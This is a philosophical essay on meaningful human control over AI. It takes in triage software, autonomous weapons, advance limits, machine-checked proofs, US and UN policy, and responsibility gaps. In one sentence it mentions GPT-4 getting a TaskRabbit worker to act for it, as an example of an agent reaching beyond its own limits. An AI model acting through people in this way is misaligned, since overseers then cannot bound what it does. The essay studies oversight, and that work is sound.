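ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A reviewer with four seconds per output has the authority to refuse any output but almost no ability to tell which ones are wrong. Under this rule, she can bear very little responsibility for individual errors. An employer could satisfy the rule simply by declaring that its reviewers are responsible for nothing. The fourth property prevents this by requiring that someone made the relevant decisions knowing they were responsible for them.

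The moral operating domain also helps with an objection to Veluwenkamp. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Designers could deal with this by ruling that the car should not evaluate a passenger's choice of destination. Designers would have to decide many such questions, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morality. They want people, not the software, to decide when a system may cross those boundaries.

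### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski mainly argues that even a complete list of the right reasons may not single out one answer. He uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, an extra hundred pounds a year for the lawyer would settle the choice, and it might not. Kozlovski calls this underdetermination by reasons. He thinks it is common and can arise when doctors decide which of two patients should get an organ.

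This situation could easily arise in an emergency department. One doctor is free and two patients are waiting: a violinist who may lose some movement in a finger, and an elderly woman who is in severe pain but no danger. The software has to put one of them first. If it scores them at 0.71 and 0.70, one patient appears to have the stronger claim. But the order may come from weights that nobody chose, as with the applicant whose loan score depended on a random starting point. Kozlovski makes a related objection to a proposal for ordering a system's reasons on a numerical scale, because such a scale assumes a common unit of measurement that may not exist.

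Underdetermination makes tracing harder too. Suppose a system recommends giving a liver to patient A, and the doctor has to explain this to patient B's family. She can say that A is younger, but B may have an equally respectable claim on other grounds. To answer for the choice, she would need to know how the system weighed these claims and be willing to defend that weighting.

Designers could have the system decline to make a recommendation in such cases, but if the cases are as common as Kozlovski thinks, the system might not be much use. Another approach comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a person facing such a choice can commit herself to one option and so give herself a reason to take it. Kozlovski leaves open how either idea would work in practice. It seems people could make the commitment in advance. The department could decide that, whenever the medical reasons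 leave a choice open, the patient who arrived first goes first, and the software could apply that rule. Tracking would then require the system to stay within the options that reasons allow, and people would have chosen how it picks among them.

### Which people should control what

A more basic objection is that tracking doesn't by itself require a person. Software whose rankings responded to every relevant moral reason could meet the condition without anyone taking part in its decisions. Its control would be "human" only in the sense that chess commentators call a move human when it is the kind a person would make. Some philosophers also doubt that such software is possible, arguing that a machine that cannot value anything cannot act for moral reasons.

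Defenders of the account can answer that tracking only requires the behaviour of the whole arrangement to vary with the reasons, and that a person may be the part that makes it vary. They can also point to tracing, which does require a person. But as worded, tracing allows that person to be anyone in the system's design history. An engineer who understood the triage software and accepted responsibility for it would qualify even if she had retired five years ago and could not help the department on a busy night. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' demand for ability and authority is needed to rule her out.

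Understanding is also only one part of control. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, lists five:

1. The thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions.
2. One understands it.
3. One can monitor it.
4. One can intervene, more or less precisely and often.
5. One can change it or stop it.

Nyholm notes that these are often spread across several people. In a hospital, the engineers may understand the software while the nurses monitor it and only the board can get rid of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't say who needs which part. For the triage software, a reasonable division might look like this:

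| Person | What she can control | What she needs for this |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | The training data, and which facts about a patient the software uses | Knowledge of the patients the hospital treats |
| Nurse | Whether a patient's rank stands | The readings behind the rank, and time to look at them |
| Patient | What the staff know about her condition | A way to find out what the software has missed, and to ask for another assessment |
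| Hospital board | Whether the department uses the software at all | Figures on the patients it ranked too low |
| Government | Which uses are lawful | Independent tests |

Tracking and tracing are most likely to leave out the patient, because both conditions focus on people who design, deploy or operate the system. Yet she may be the only one who knows that her chest pain started an hour ago. If nobody tells her that software is ranking her, or that it has no record of the pain, she can't correct it. Being able to correct it gives her a kind of control without making her responsible for the ranking, so a full account of who should have control cannot rest on responsibility alone.

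### Wood's thermostat

Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over things that don't respond to moral reasons. His office thermostat can't respond to his reason for keeping a vulnerable colleague warm, but he still controls it. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to respond to reasons, because nobody expects a weapon to make decisions.

One reply is to count Wood as part of the system. He knows about his colleague and can turn up the heat, so Wood and the thermostat together respond to the reason. Wood thinks he would keep control even if he could change the setting only early in the morning and forgot about his colleague then. Defenders of tracking can accept this too, since guidance control does not require a person to act on every reason she has. But the reply makes the tracking condition much easier to meet. Almost any device would pass if it had a thoughtful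 owner, so the condition would be little help in designing one.

The disagreement is about where the machine belongs in Fischer's two-part test for consequences. The first part concerns the person's deliberation, and the second concerns whether a different movement would have changed the result. A thermostat belongs in the second part, where it only has to respond to Wood's hand. It does, since the room would have been warmer if he had chosen a higher setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put the machine in the first part, as though it shared in the deliberation.

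That is a poor description of a thermostat but a better one of triage software. Wood tells his thermostat what temperature to keep, whereas the hospital doesn't tell its software which patient should go first. The software settles that after the hospital has given its instructions. If a moral reason bears on the order of the patients, something has to respond to it at that stage, or nothing will. So Wood's example shows that tracking is not necessary for every machine, but it does seem necessary where people leave morally important choices to the system. (Wood's own view is that people can keep enough control by restricting in advance what a system may do.)

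### Whether a person has to be present

On the tracking and tracing account, having a person present is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful control. Suppose a nurse had to approve every ranking made by the software that puts ambulance patients first, but her screen showed only each patient's name and rank. She could stop any ranking, but the man with the heart attack would still wait because she couldn't see that he needed care sooner. A person's presence isn't necessary either, because the version of the software that met both conditions had nobody approving its rankings.

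Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw the same conclusion about weapons. They reject both the view that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens and the view that a commander has enough control if she follows the official targeting procedure. A procedure can require her to make judgements that she is not able to make. Before using an autonomous weapon, she would have to judge, among other things, whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could tamper with it.

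A person's presence can still be the only practical way to meet the conditions. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that robotic weapons could not track the relevant reasons on an unpredictable battlefield, and that a weapon attacking there without supervision would be out of control. The same can be true in a hospital. If a woman says that her mother has never been this confused before, and the software cannot take that in, a nurse has to hear it and be able to change the mother's rank. Whether a system needs a reviewer therefore depends on which reasons the rest of the system would miss, and a reviewer helps only if they can recognise those reasons.

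A person who is present also has a duty to find out what her role allows her to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency but can override it. Before he flies, a pilot should check whether the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision he is then unable to avoid. But he has to rely on engineers and inspectors, and if they failed him, the responsibility may be theirs. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, a nurse should ask what the software bases its rankings on before she agrees to approve them. If the hospital won't tell her, it should bear much of the blame for what she misses.

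### If the machine alone would decide better

Suppose the triage software, on its own, ranks 8 in every 1,000 urgent patients too low. When nurses can override it, the figure rises to 12, because their overrides introduce more errors than they correct. In a hospital with 5,000 urgent patients a year, that is 60 dangerous waits instead of 40. It is hard to see why the nurses should keep this control.

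If control matters only as a means to safety, people shouldn't want more direct control when it makes them less safe. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. When a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops at once and causes a crash.

But Nyholm argues that some control is also good in itself. Many philosophers regard self-control as part of virtue, dignity or personal autonomy, whatever else it achieves. When an AI system pursues its users' goals, it may be an extension of their own agency, and controlling it may then be a form of self-control. Nyholm applies this to organisations as well, so a hospital that keeps control of its software could be showing a kind of virtue. (He thinks control over other people is bad in itself, and that it may therefore be distasteful to want complete control over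 a robot that closely resembles a person.)

Even if he is right, the hospital's virtue hardly seems worth twenty dangerous waits a year. Self-control also doesn't always require direct control. Someone who gives a friend her car keys before drinking exercises self-control by giving up direct control of the car. A hospital could do the same by taking the override away from its nurses, as long as it kept checking the results and could give the override back.

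A stronger reason for keeping some control is that "better" depends on a standard. Software may be better than people at applying a standard, since it doesn't get tired or have a bad day, but that doesn't make it better at deciding what the standard should be. The figures of 8 and 12 in 1,000 mean something only because people have decided which patients count as urgent. Suppose the software had learned to make older patients wait longer. Testing it against past decisions could not show whether that was right, and might even count it as accurate if past staff had done the same. Somebody would have to know that the software was doing this and judge whether age should count.

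People have often judged such questions badly, and a machine might produce a good argument for changing the standard. The hospital's doctors could defend the new standard to a patient if they accepted the argument because they understood it and found it convincing, but not if they merely adopted rankings that contained the standard. The hospital may therefore have good reason to stop its nurses from overriding the software, but it would still need people to decide whether an 80-year-old should wait longer than a 30-year-old with the same symptoms.

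## Control set in advance, with no one watching

A hospital that stopped its nurses from overriding triage software could still check the results every week and restore the override. Someone who fires a weapon that nobody can recall cannot make that kind of correction afterwards. Wood argues that the person firing it can still have meaningful control over it, provided they set the right limits beforehand.

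Wood's opponents, including Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, want a person to control each individual attack. He calls this a ban in disguise, because a weapon that needs a person for every attack is not autonomous. He adds that the rule would also outlaw defences that armed forces already use, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, when there is often no time to wait for a person.

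### Limits a user can set before release

The simplest limits are in the hardware. In Wood's examples, a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a large building, a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and a weapon without a visible-light camera can't pick people out by race. Users can also program a weapon to switch itself off an hour after launch.

Then the user chooses a place and time where the people and objects she wants to spare are probably absent. She also sets the target parameters, which are the readings an object must produce before the weapon attacks it. If the weapon has radar, microphones and a sensor for ground vibration, she can require all three to agree. She can also require a higher level of confidence, or load a list of markings so that the weapon never strikes objects that carry them. Sometimes she has to relax a requirement.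 Tanks hardly shake soft ground, for example, so a weapon that required vibration there might never fire.

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh's 2016 article in The Conversation, *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. In the policy loop, someone sets the rules that a weapon follows. In the firing loop, someone or something applies those rules by selecting a target and attacking it. The Patriot anti-missile system has people in both loops, since programmers enter its targeting rules and an operator presses a button before it fires. A naval mine has people only in the policy loop, and Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, has people in neither.

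Welsh wanted people in both loops wherever the fighting is slow enough, and he wanted to ban any weapon that makes its own rules. Wood requires people only in the policy loop, so he has to show that careful preparation can make up for what a person loses by being absent when the weapon fires.

### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. He gives no figures, so suppose that by day there are 20 enemy tanks and 10 bulldozers in the area, and that the weapon is equally likely to attack any of them. The share of possible targets that are wrong is

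10 ÷ (20 + 10) ≈ 33%

At night the construction workers go home. Suppose there is an even chance that one bulldozer is still out, so that the commander expects 0.5 on average. The share is then

0.5 ÷ (20 + 0.5) ≈ 2.4%

The commander has made the risk nearly fourteen times smaller just by choosing when to release the weapon, which is no better at recognising bulldozers than it was at noon.

She can combine this with other limits. A weapon that fires four missiles, each at a different vehicle, has about an 82 per cent chance of hitting at least one bulldozer by day and a 10 per cent chance at night. With a single missile, the chances are 33 and 2.4 per cent. She could also add a camera. Suppose it makes the weapon hold its fire on nine of the ten bulldozers and, by mistake, on two of the tanks. By day, that leaves 18 tanks and one bulldozer as possible targets, so about 5 per cent of them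 are bulldozers. But an ordinary camera is little use in the dark, so she can't get the full benefit of both the camera and attacking at night.

The commander has a good deal of moral control here. She knows which mistake the weapon makes and what makes it likely, and she can decide whether destroying the tanks is worth the remaining risk. Wood says that if the weapon hits a bulldozer, the commander was still in control of it, because she released it knowing this could happen.

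She should still ask where the 0.5 comes from. It could also stand for a 1 in 20 chance that a road crew is out with all ten bulldozers. Most nights would have no bulldozers, but on a night when the crew was working, a third of the possible targets would be wrong again. Calling the road authority might protect the drivers more than a better sensor would.

### Errors that nobody listed

The commander can do these sums only because she knows that bulldozers are the problem. Suppose the weapon also mistakes fire engines for tanks, and nobody has tested it on one. That night a barn catches fire and four fire engines arrive. The true share of wrong targets is now

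(0.5 + 4) ÷ (20 + 0.5 + 4) ≈ 18%

and her own estimate is still 2.4 per cent. She is in the same position as the officials who didn't know that shared addresses mattered. Someone watching through a camera might have recognised the fire engines and stopped the attack, although nobody had thought of them beforehand. That is the best argument for having a person present, at least where the attack is slow enough and the picture clear enough for her to use it.

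Some advance limits don't depend on a list of errors, though. A weapon with a range of five miles can't hit a city beyond that range, whatever it mistakes for a tank. Range and payload limit the harm even from faults that nobody has imagined, whereas waiting until night helps only with things that are absent at night. Wood correctly treats all these limits as ways of narrowing the possible outcomes, but the difference between them matters when nobody can list what might go wrong.

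A list of errors can also go out of date, which is one reason to agree with Wood when he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. If a weapon has changed how it identifies tanks since it was tested, a commander can learn little about it from the test results.

Wood also assumes that users are trying to obey the law, since there is little point in discussing rules for people who will ignore them. Welsh's article in The Conversation begins with a case that this assumption excludes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a swarm of tens of millions of armed drones sent to kill, for example, every man of a certain age in a city. Whoever set the targets might have excellent control over the swarm, and the danger is that this person would need hardly anyone's help. If manufacturers built the drones so that a person had to approve each strike, the attacker would need many willing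 people, and some might refuse.

### A recommender with a person approving each strike

Wood distinguishes two ways of using a machine. A will-extending system carries out what a person has already decided to do. With a will-offloading system, the person lets the machine form the judgement and then adopts it as her own. His main example of offloading is decision-support software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets. Wood thinks officers who simply defer to it have no meaningful control, even though they approve every strike.

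The bulldozers show how this could happen. Suppose the same sensors feed a recommender instead of a weapon. By day, it sends an officer 30 targets, each shown only as the word "tank" and a map reference. She approves all 30, and ten of them are bulldozers. Unlike the commander who released the weapon at night, she is in the loop for every strike. But she doesn't know there are any bulldozer drivers, whereas the commander decided how much danger to put them in. A rule that only required a person to approve each strike would allow the officer's system and forbid the commander's.

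Wood considers the objection that somebody also set up the recommender, chose its parameters and told staff to act on its results, which resembles what the commander did. He answers that the two cases differ in kind. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole engagement before she releases it, including the targets, the bystanders and the limits. People who use a recommender become involved only after it has produced an answer, which then influences everything they think about the case, partly because of automation bias.

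This seems too strong. A commander could decide to use the recommender only at night, and then about 2.4 per cent of its recommendations would be wrong even if the officer never checked them. A commander in a hurry could release the autonomous weapon with the last unit's settings, and she would be offloading her judgement too. So the distinction depends mostly on how people use a system. Wood partly accepts this, since he says design and training affect whether a recommender makes someone a better judge or a cog.

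Someone who knows that nobody can stop a weapon after release has a strong reason to get the limits right. When a system only makes recommendations to an officer, the people who set it up can assume that the officer will catch its mistakes, and the officer can assume that they have already dealt with them. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, has a similar worry. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, presents generals who trust their dashboards too much as a bigger risk than killer drones.

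Having the officer there can still help, because with a clear photograph of each vehicle she could have rejected all ten bulldozers, which the commander could not do after release.

### Agents that can do many things

People who use general-purpose AI agents can also limit in advance which accounts an agent may open, how much it may spend and how long it may run. These limits work like a missile's range. An agent whose payment card has a £200 limit can't spend £300 with it, however badly it has misunderstood its instructions.

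Target parameters are much harder to carry over to AI agents. The anti-tank weapon does one thing, and its commander can at least try to list the objects it might confuse with a tank. An agent told to sort out a business trip might write to a client, cancel a meeting or accept a contract. Each can go wrong in its own way, and no sensor can identify an email that the user would not have wanted to send.

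An agent can also act through people, unlike a missile, whose direct effects end near where it lands. An agent's message can lead its reader to do something the agent could not do itself, as when GPT-4 asked the TaskRabbit worker for help. Limiting an agent's own actions therefore does not always limit the results.

So Wood's argument extends only partly to agents. A user can limit how much harm an agent can do directly by keeping its permissions narrow, but this gives her little say over which of the permitted things it does. Wood thinks that responsible use of an autonomous weapon requires narrow limits of place and time, and that its program should not be open-ended, whereas people buy general-purpose agents largely because they are open-ended.

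Weapons may be moving the same way. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari describes networks in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it, and another unit fires. These roles can change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to predict which combination will make up the weapon, and a commander can hardly know the typical mistakes of a combination that has never existed.

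### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Software engineers can control a program in advance without a list of errors, by proving that it has a certain property and having a computer check the proof. This is slow work for people. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs too.

People first state a property precisely, for example that a program never uses memory outside its own area on any input up to a certain size. A model then writes a proof that the code has this property. A separate program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules of logic. People need to understand the stated property and trust the checker, but they don't need to trust the model or even follow the proof. The researchers who posted the spanning-tree paper, by contrast, had checked its argument themselves.

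No amount of testing could do the same job. An input of just 16 bytes can take

2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

different values. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. A proof covers every one of them, including inputs that no attacker has thought of yet. If a commander had a guarantee of this kind about her weapon's targets, the fire engines would not have been a surprise.

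But a proof covers only the statement proved. Suppose engineers prove that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it does only one thing at a time. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or a program doing several things at once. It also doesn't show that the program does anything useful. A program with no memory errors can still miscalculate someone's tax or send their passwords to a stranger.

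People can also state a property that isn't quite what they meant. Suppose they want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and they require only that the output be in order:

out₁ ≤ out₂ ≤ … ≤ outₙ

A program that throws the numbers away and returns an empty list meets this requirement. Programmers also have to specify that the output must contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Most would notice this gap, but they may not notice a similar one in a more complicated task.

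A proof about the anti-tank weapon guarantees less about what happens in the world. Engineers might prove that the weapon never fires after 4 a.m. by its own clock, or when its GPS receiver places it outside a chosen square of the map. If the enemy feeds the receiver a false position, the proof still holds, but the weapon may be outside the square. Engineers could not prove that the weapon never fires at a bulldozer while still firing at tanks, because the software has only sensor readings to go on, and a bulldozer can produce the same readings as a tank.

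For AI agents, proofs are probably most useful for the ordinary software around the model. Engineers could put a small payment program between an agent and the user's bank, and prove that the program never pays out more than £200 in total, whatever the agent requests. This would work even if nobody understood the agent. The user would know the most she could lose through that program, but not whether the agent would spend the money on anything she wanted.

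### What official rules require

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Providence's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) points out that the policy has never required a human in the loop at all times, although officials sometimes reassure audiences that it does. In a 2018 white paper, the US government said that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon.

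Most of the directive's detailed requirements apply before release. Senior officials must approve the weapons it covers before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. Tests have to show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. If machine learning changes how it operates, testers have to start again. The directive therefore requires advance control and not presence. (It doesn't apply to mines or to cyber capabilities, so software that attacks computer networks by itself falls outside it.)

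In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) complains that the directive covers the development of these weapons at length but their use only briefly. Deveraux also argues that people are always in control of autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. By that standard, no one could ever lose control of one, and even a commander who had never heard about the bulldozers would be in control. Wood's condition, that the user must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, is better. Deveraux's practical proposals come close to meeting it, since they include training and certifying the people who plan these attacks, a checklist of restrictions for each mission, and an investigation when something goes wrong.

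The UN talks on these weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. By December 2025 the government experts had a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase left open when people had to exercise it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking delegates whether it allowed for control before a weapon selects its target. The measures listed in the draft suggest that it did, because they are close to Wood's:

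- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission's parameters without a person, including through learning in real time;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

None of these requires anyone to watch, since a self-destruct timer would satisfy the last one. The draft does require a human to assess the legal obligations, but that person could do so before release.

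The experts disagreed until their final session about whether people must be able to control a weapon throughout its operation. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout the operation, which would have required something close to presence. Its delegate said the proposal contradicted the idea of autonomy and could not work in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Israel welcomed a change from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", because the older order could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. Bangladesh worried that indirect control could become "merely remote or procedural".

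The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the new word order. The chair said, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control. The wording seems to permit control set in advance, and governments that want more than that will find it hard to rely on the text.

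The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also told the experts that the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Still, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two restrictions that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by people or that target them. The other would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may have only civilians on board by the time the weapon strikes it, and a soldier may be wounded or try to surrender.

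These restrictions would deal with a weakness of advance control, which is that the facts can change after release. They would not have saved the bulldozers, because limiting what a commander may aim at doesn't change which objects her weapon misidentifies as targets.

In November 2026 the treaty's 128 member states met to decide what to do next. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that they reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

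That outcome does not require anyone who uses such a weapon to be present or to set controls in advance. For now, commanders have to rely on the existing law of war, which the ICRC reads as already obliging them to anticipate and limit what their weapons do. A commander who releases an anti-tank weapon without finding out what else it attacks would have trouble showing that she had met this obligation.

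## Whether the failure is missing responsibility or missing control

People can blame a commander who never asked what else her weapon attacks. It is harder to say who is responsible if she did ask, the engineers had tested the weapon properly, and it still killed someone for a reason nobody had thought of. Some philosophers think a death like this leaves a responsibility gap. Others think responsibility is never missing in this way, and that people lack control instead.

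### The argument for a gap

Matthias gave the argument its standard form, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows the relevant facts and has enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of some learning machines can't predict or control what those machines will do in a particular situation.
3. So they are not responsible for it, and nobody else has more control than they do.
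4. People will go on using these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that there will be more and more harms for which the usual ways of assigning responsibility give no just answer.

One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999 and that could learn new ways of walking. He imagines an advanced version that learns that galloping saves battery power. It gallops around a flat, runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody.

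Even if nobody is responsible, there is a responsibility gap only if somebody ought to be. Matthias accepted that nobody was to blame when a NASA technician lost a vehicle on Mars, so he needs a reason to treat the child's injury differently. The second premise is also weaker than it looks, because Sony could have limited the robot's speed even if it didn't predict the galloping.

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He says that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

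Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has made no error, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. He considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyers of the danger, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
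- The commander is like an officer who fires artillery knowing that some shells may go astray. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame her for its choices.
- The machine is not responsible unless people could punish it, which would require it to be able to suffer. If it could suffer as people do, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

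Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but too immature to be responsible for what they do. He says nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

That comparison seems to count against him. Most people would severely blame the man who armed the children. He couldn't defend himself by saying that he hadn't chosen the victims, because the wrong he did was to hand that choice to children. A commander who sends out a weapon that is no better than a child at choosing targets seems to be in the same position.

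### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although there is no human being whom people can blame for it. Their argument has six steps:

1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. There is no human being whom people can blame for it.
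3. If blame is fitting, people have a reason to blame someone.
4. If people have a reason to blame someone, they can do so.
5. So if blame is fitting, people can blame someone.
6. So steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

The argument also needs the premise that the artificial agent can't take the blame itself. Otherwise step 5 could be true because people can blame the agent, and it wouldn't conflict with step 2. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept this premise for present machines, though they think many organisations are moral agents and so can deserve blame.

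The argument depends most on step 4, which applies a general principle, "reason implies can", taken from the philosopher Bart Streumer. The principle is plausible in many cases. Nobody now has a reason to prevent last year's flood, however good that would have been. It is less plausible for a debtor who has gambled away the money she owes. She can't repay it, but it would be odd if gambling had removed her reason to. A defender of the principle could say that she now has a different reason, to apologise and repay what she can.

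Even if the principle is true, "can" is ambiguous here. If it means that people are able to blame someone, step 4 is true, but people are able to blame an innocent engineer, so step 5 would be compatible with nobody deserving blame. If it means that people can blame someone justly, the conclusion follows, but "reason implies can" no longer supports step 4, because that principle concerns what people are able to do. Someone who believes in gaps would reject step 4 on this reading, because they think a harm can call for blame when no one deserves it.

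So the argument shows at most that one definition of a gap is faulty. One can consistently say that somebody ought to have been in a position to answer for a death and that nobody was. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks allow that other definitions may be useful. In the later paper *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

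### Blameless harms and distant culprits

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people believe in gaps, and this explanation does not depend on the incoherence argument. They think people are too quick to conclude that somebody deserves blame when something terrible happens. Suppose a careful driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. If she really was careful, nobody deserves blame, so there is no gap.

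Veluwenkamp and Hindriks find the same haste in an argument by the philosopher David Copp. He describes organisations that do wrong although all their members have excuses or justifications. He concludes that the organisation itself must be a moral agent, since somebody must be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that an organisation that can't respond to moral reasons is exempt from blame, however strongly people feel that it deserves some.

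People may also stop looking for a culprit too soon. A self-driving car has no operator, and the engineer whose negligence led to a crash may be far away. People who enable harm in this way can be indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use this point to answer the worry that people could exploit responsibility gaps by having a machine do wrong for them. They reply that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is to blame for doing so.

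This deals well with schemers and negligent engineers. It is less convincing when fifty people each make a mistake too small to deserve much blame, and the mistakes together kill someone. Perhaps a manager should have noticed how the mistakes could combine. If not, the total blame may be much less than seems appropriate for a death.

Finally, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that other writers wrongly take human agents as the standard. Sparrow notes that a human pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers would face a war crimes charge, and List similarly compares the responsibility people bear for an AI system's act with the responsibility a person would bear for the same act. But if the machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a young child is not blameworthy.

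This is a fair point about the machine, but it doesn't settle whether anyone else is to blame. If a toddler shoots someone, people ask who left the gun within reach. Sparrow's example of child soldiers also shows that he doesn't rely only on comparisons with adults.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is the control gap. An agent has one if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. They first proposed the idea in *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023), which used Fischer and Ravizza's term "guidance control" for what a machine should imitate.

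The definition compares two different abilities, so an engineer can't use it to measure how large a gap is. To make it usable, the paper connects it with risk. An agent has a control gap exactly when it exposes others to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its type. A drunk driver therefore has a control gap even if he gets home safely, while a sober driver who has a blameless accident doesn't.

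A gap can therefore exist long before anyone is hurt. Suppose the acceptable rate for self-driving lorries is one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, and that a new model's true rate is three. In a trial of a million kilometres, the company should expect 0.3 injuries. If accidents are independent, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.3) ≈ 74%

The company would probably finish the trial with a perfect record and a lorry three times as dangerous as it should be.

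Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. They call it second-order, because it is a duty to make sure that an agent is in a position to meet its other obligations. For a machine, the duty falls on enablers such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. If they neglect it, they are directly to blame for the gap, and indirectly to blame for any accident it causes. There are four ways to close a gap:

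- Make the artificial agent a moral agent. This is more realistic for companies than for present machines.
- Give people meaningful control over it, so that they understand the system and can correct it. In an organisation, this can mean arranging people's roles so that information reaches whoever needs it.
- Add safety barriers. Some prevent accidents, such as a limit in trading software on how much an employee can risk. Others reduce the damage, such as a backup generator.
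- Restrict where and how it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

Moral agency and meaningful human control increase the control available. Barriers and restrictions reduce the control needed, which makes them useful when nobody understands a system well.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that on this account a machine becomes acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny this, saying that the standard for machines may be higher because people forgive some flaws as part of being human but need not forgive them in something they could have built differently.

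That answers the objection as Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke state it, but they have another version. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong, so a low accident rate can't make a machine's wrong a mere accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the employee is a moral agent and the machine isn't, so if its makers met a high enough standard, there is no wrongdoer to excuse.

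It is hard to say what standard is high enough. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that designers reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person affected. If designers do this, a fatal failure may be nobody's fault, as when a properly built bridge collapses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute. Engineers largely agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI.

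### Many people who must answer

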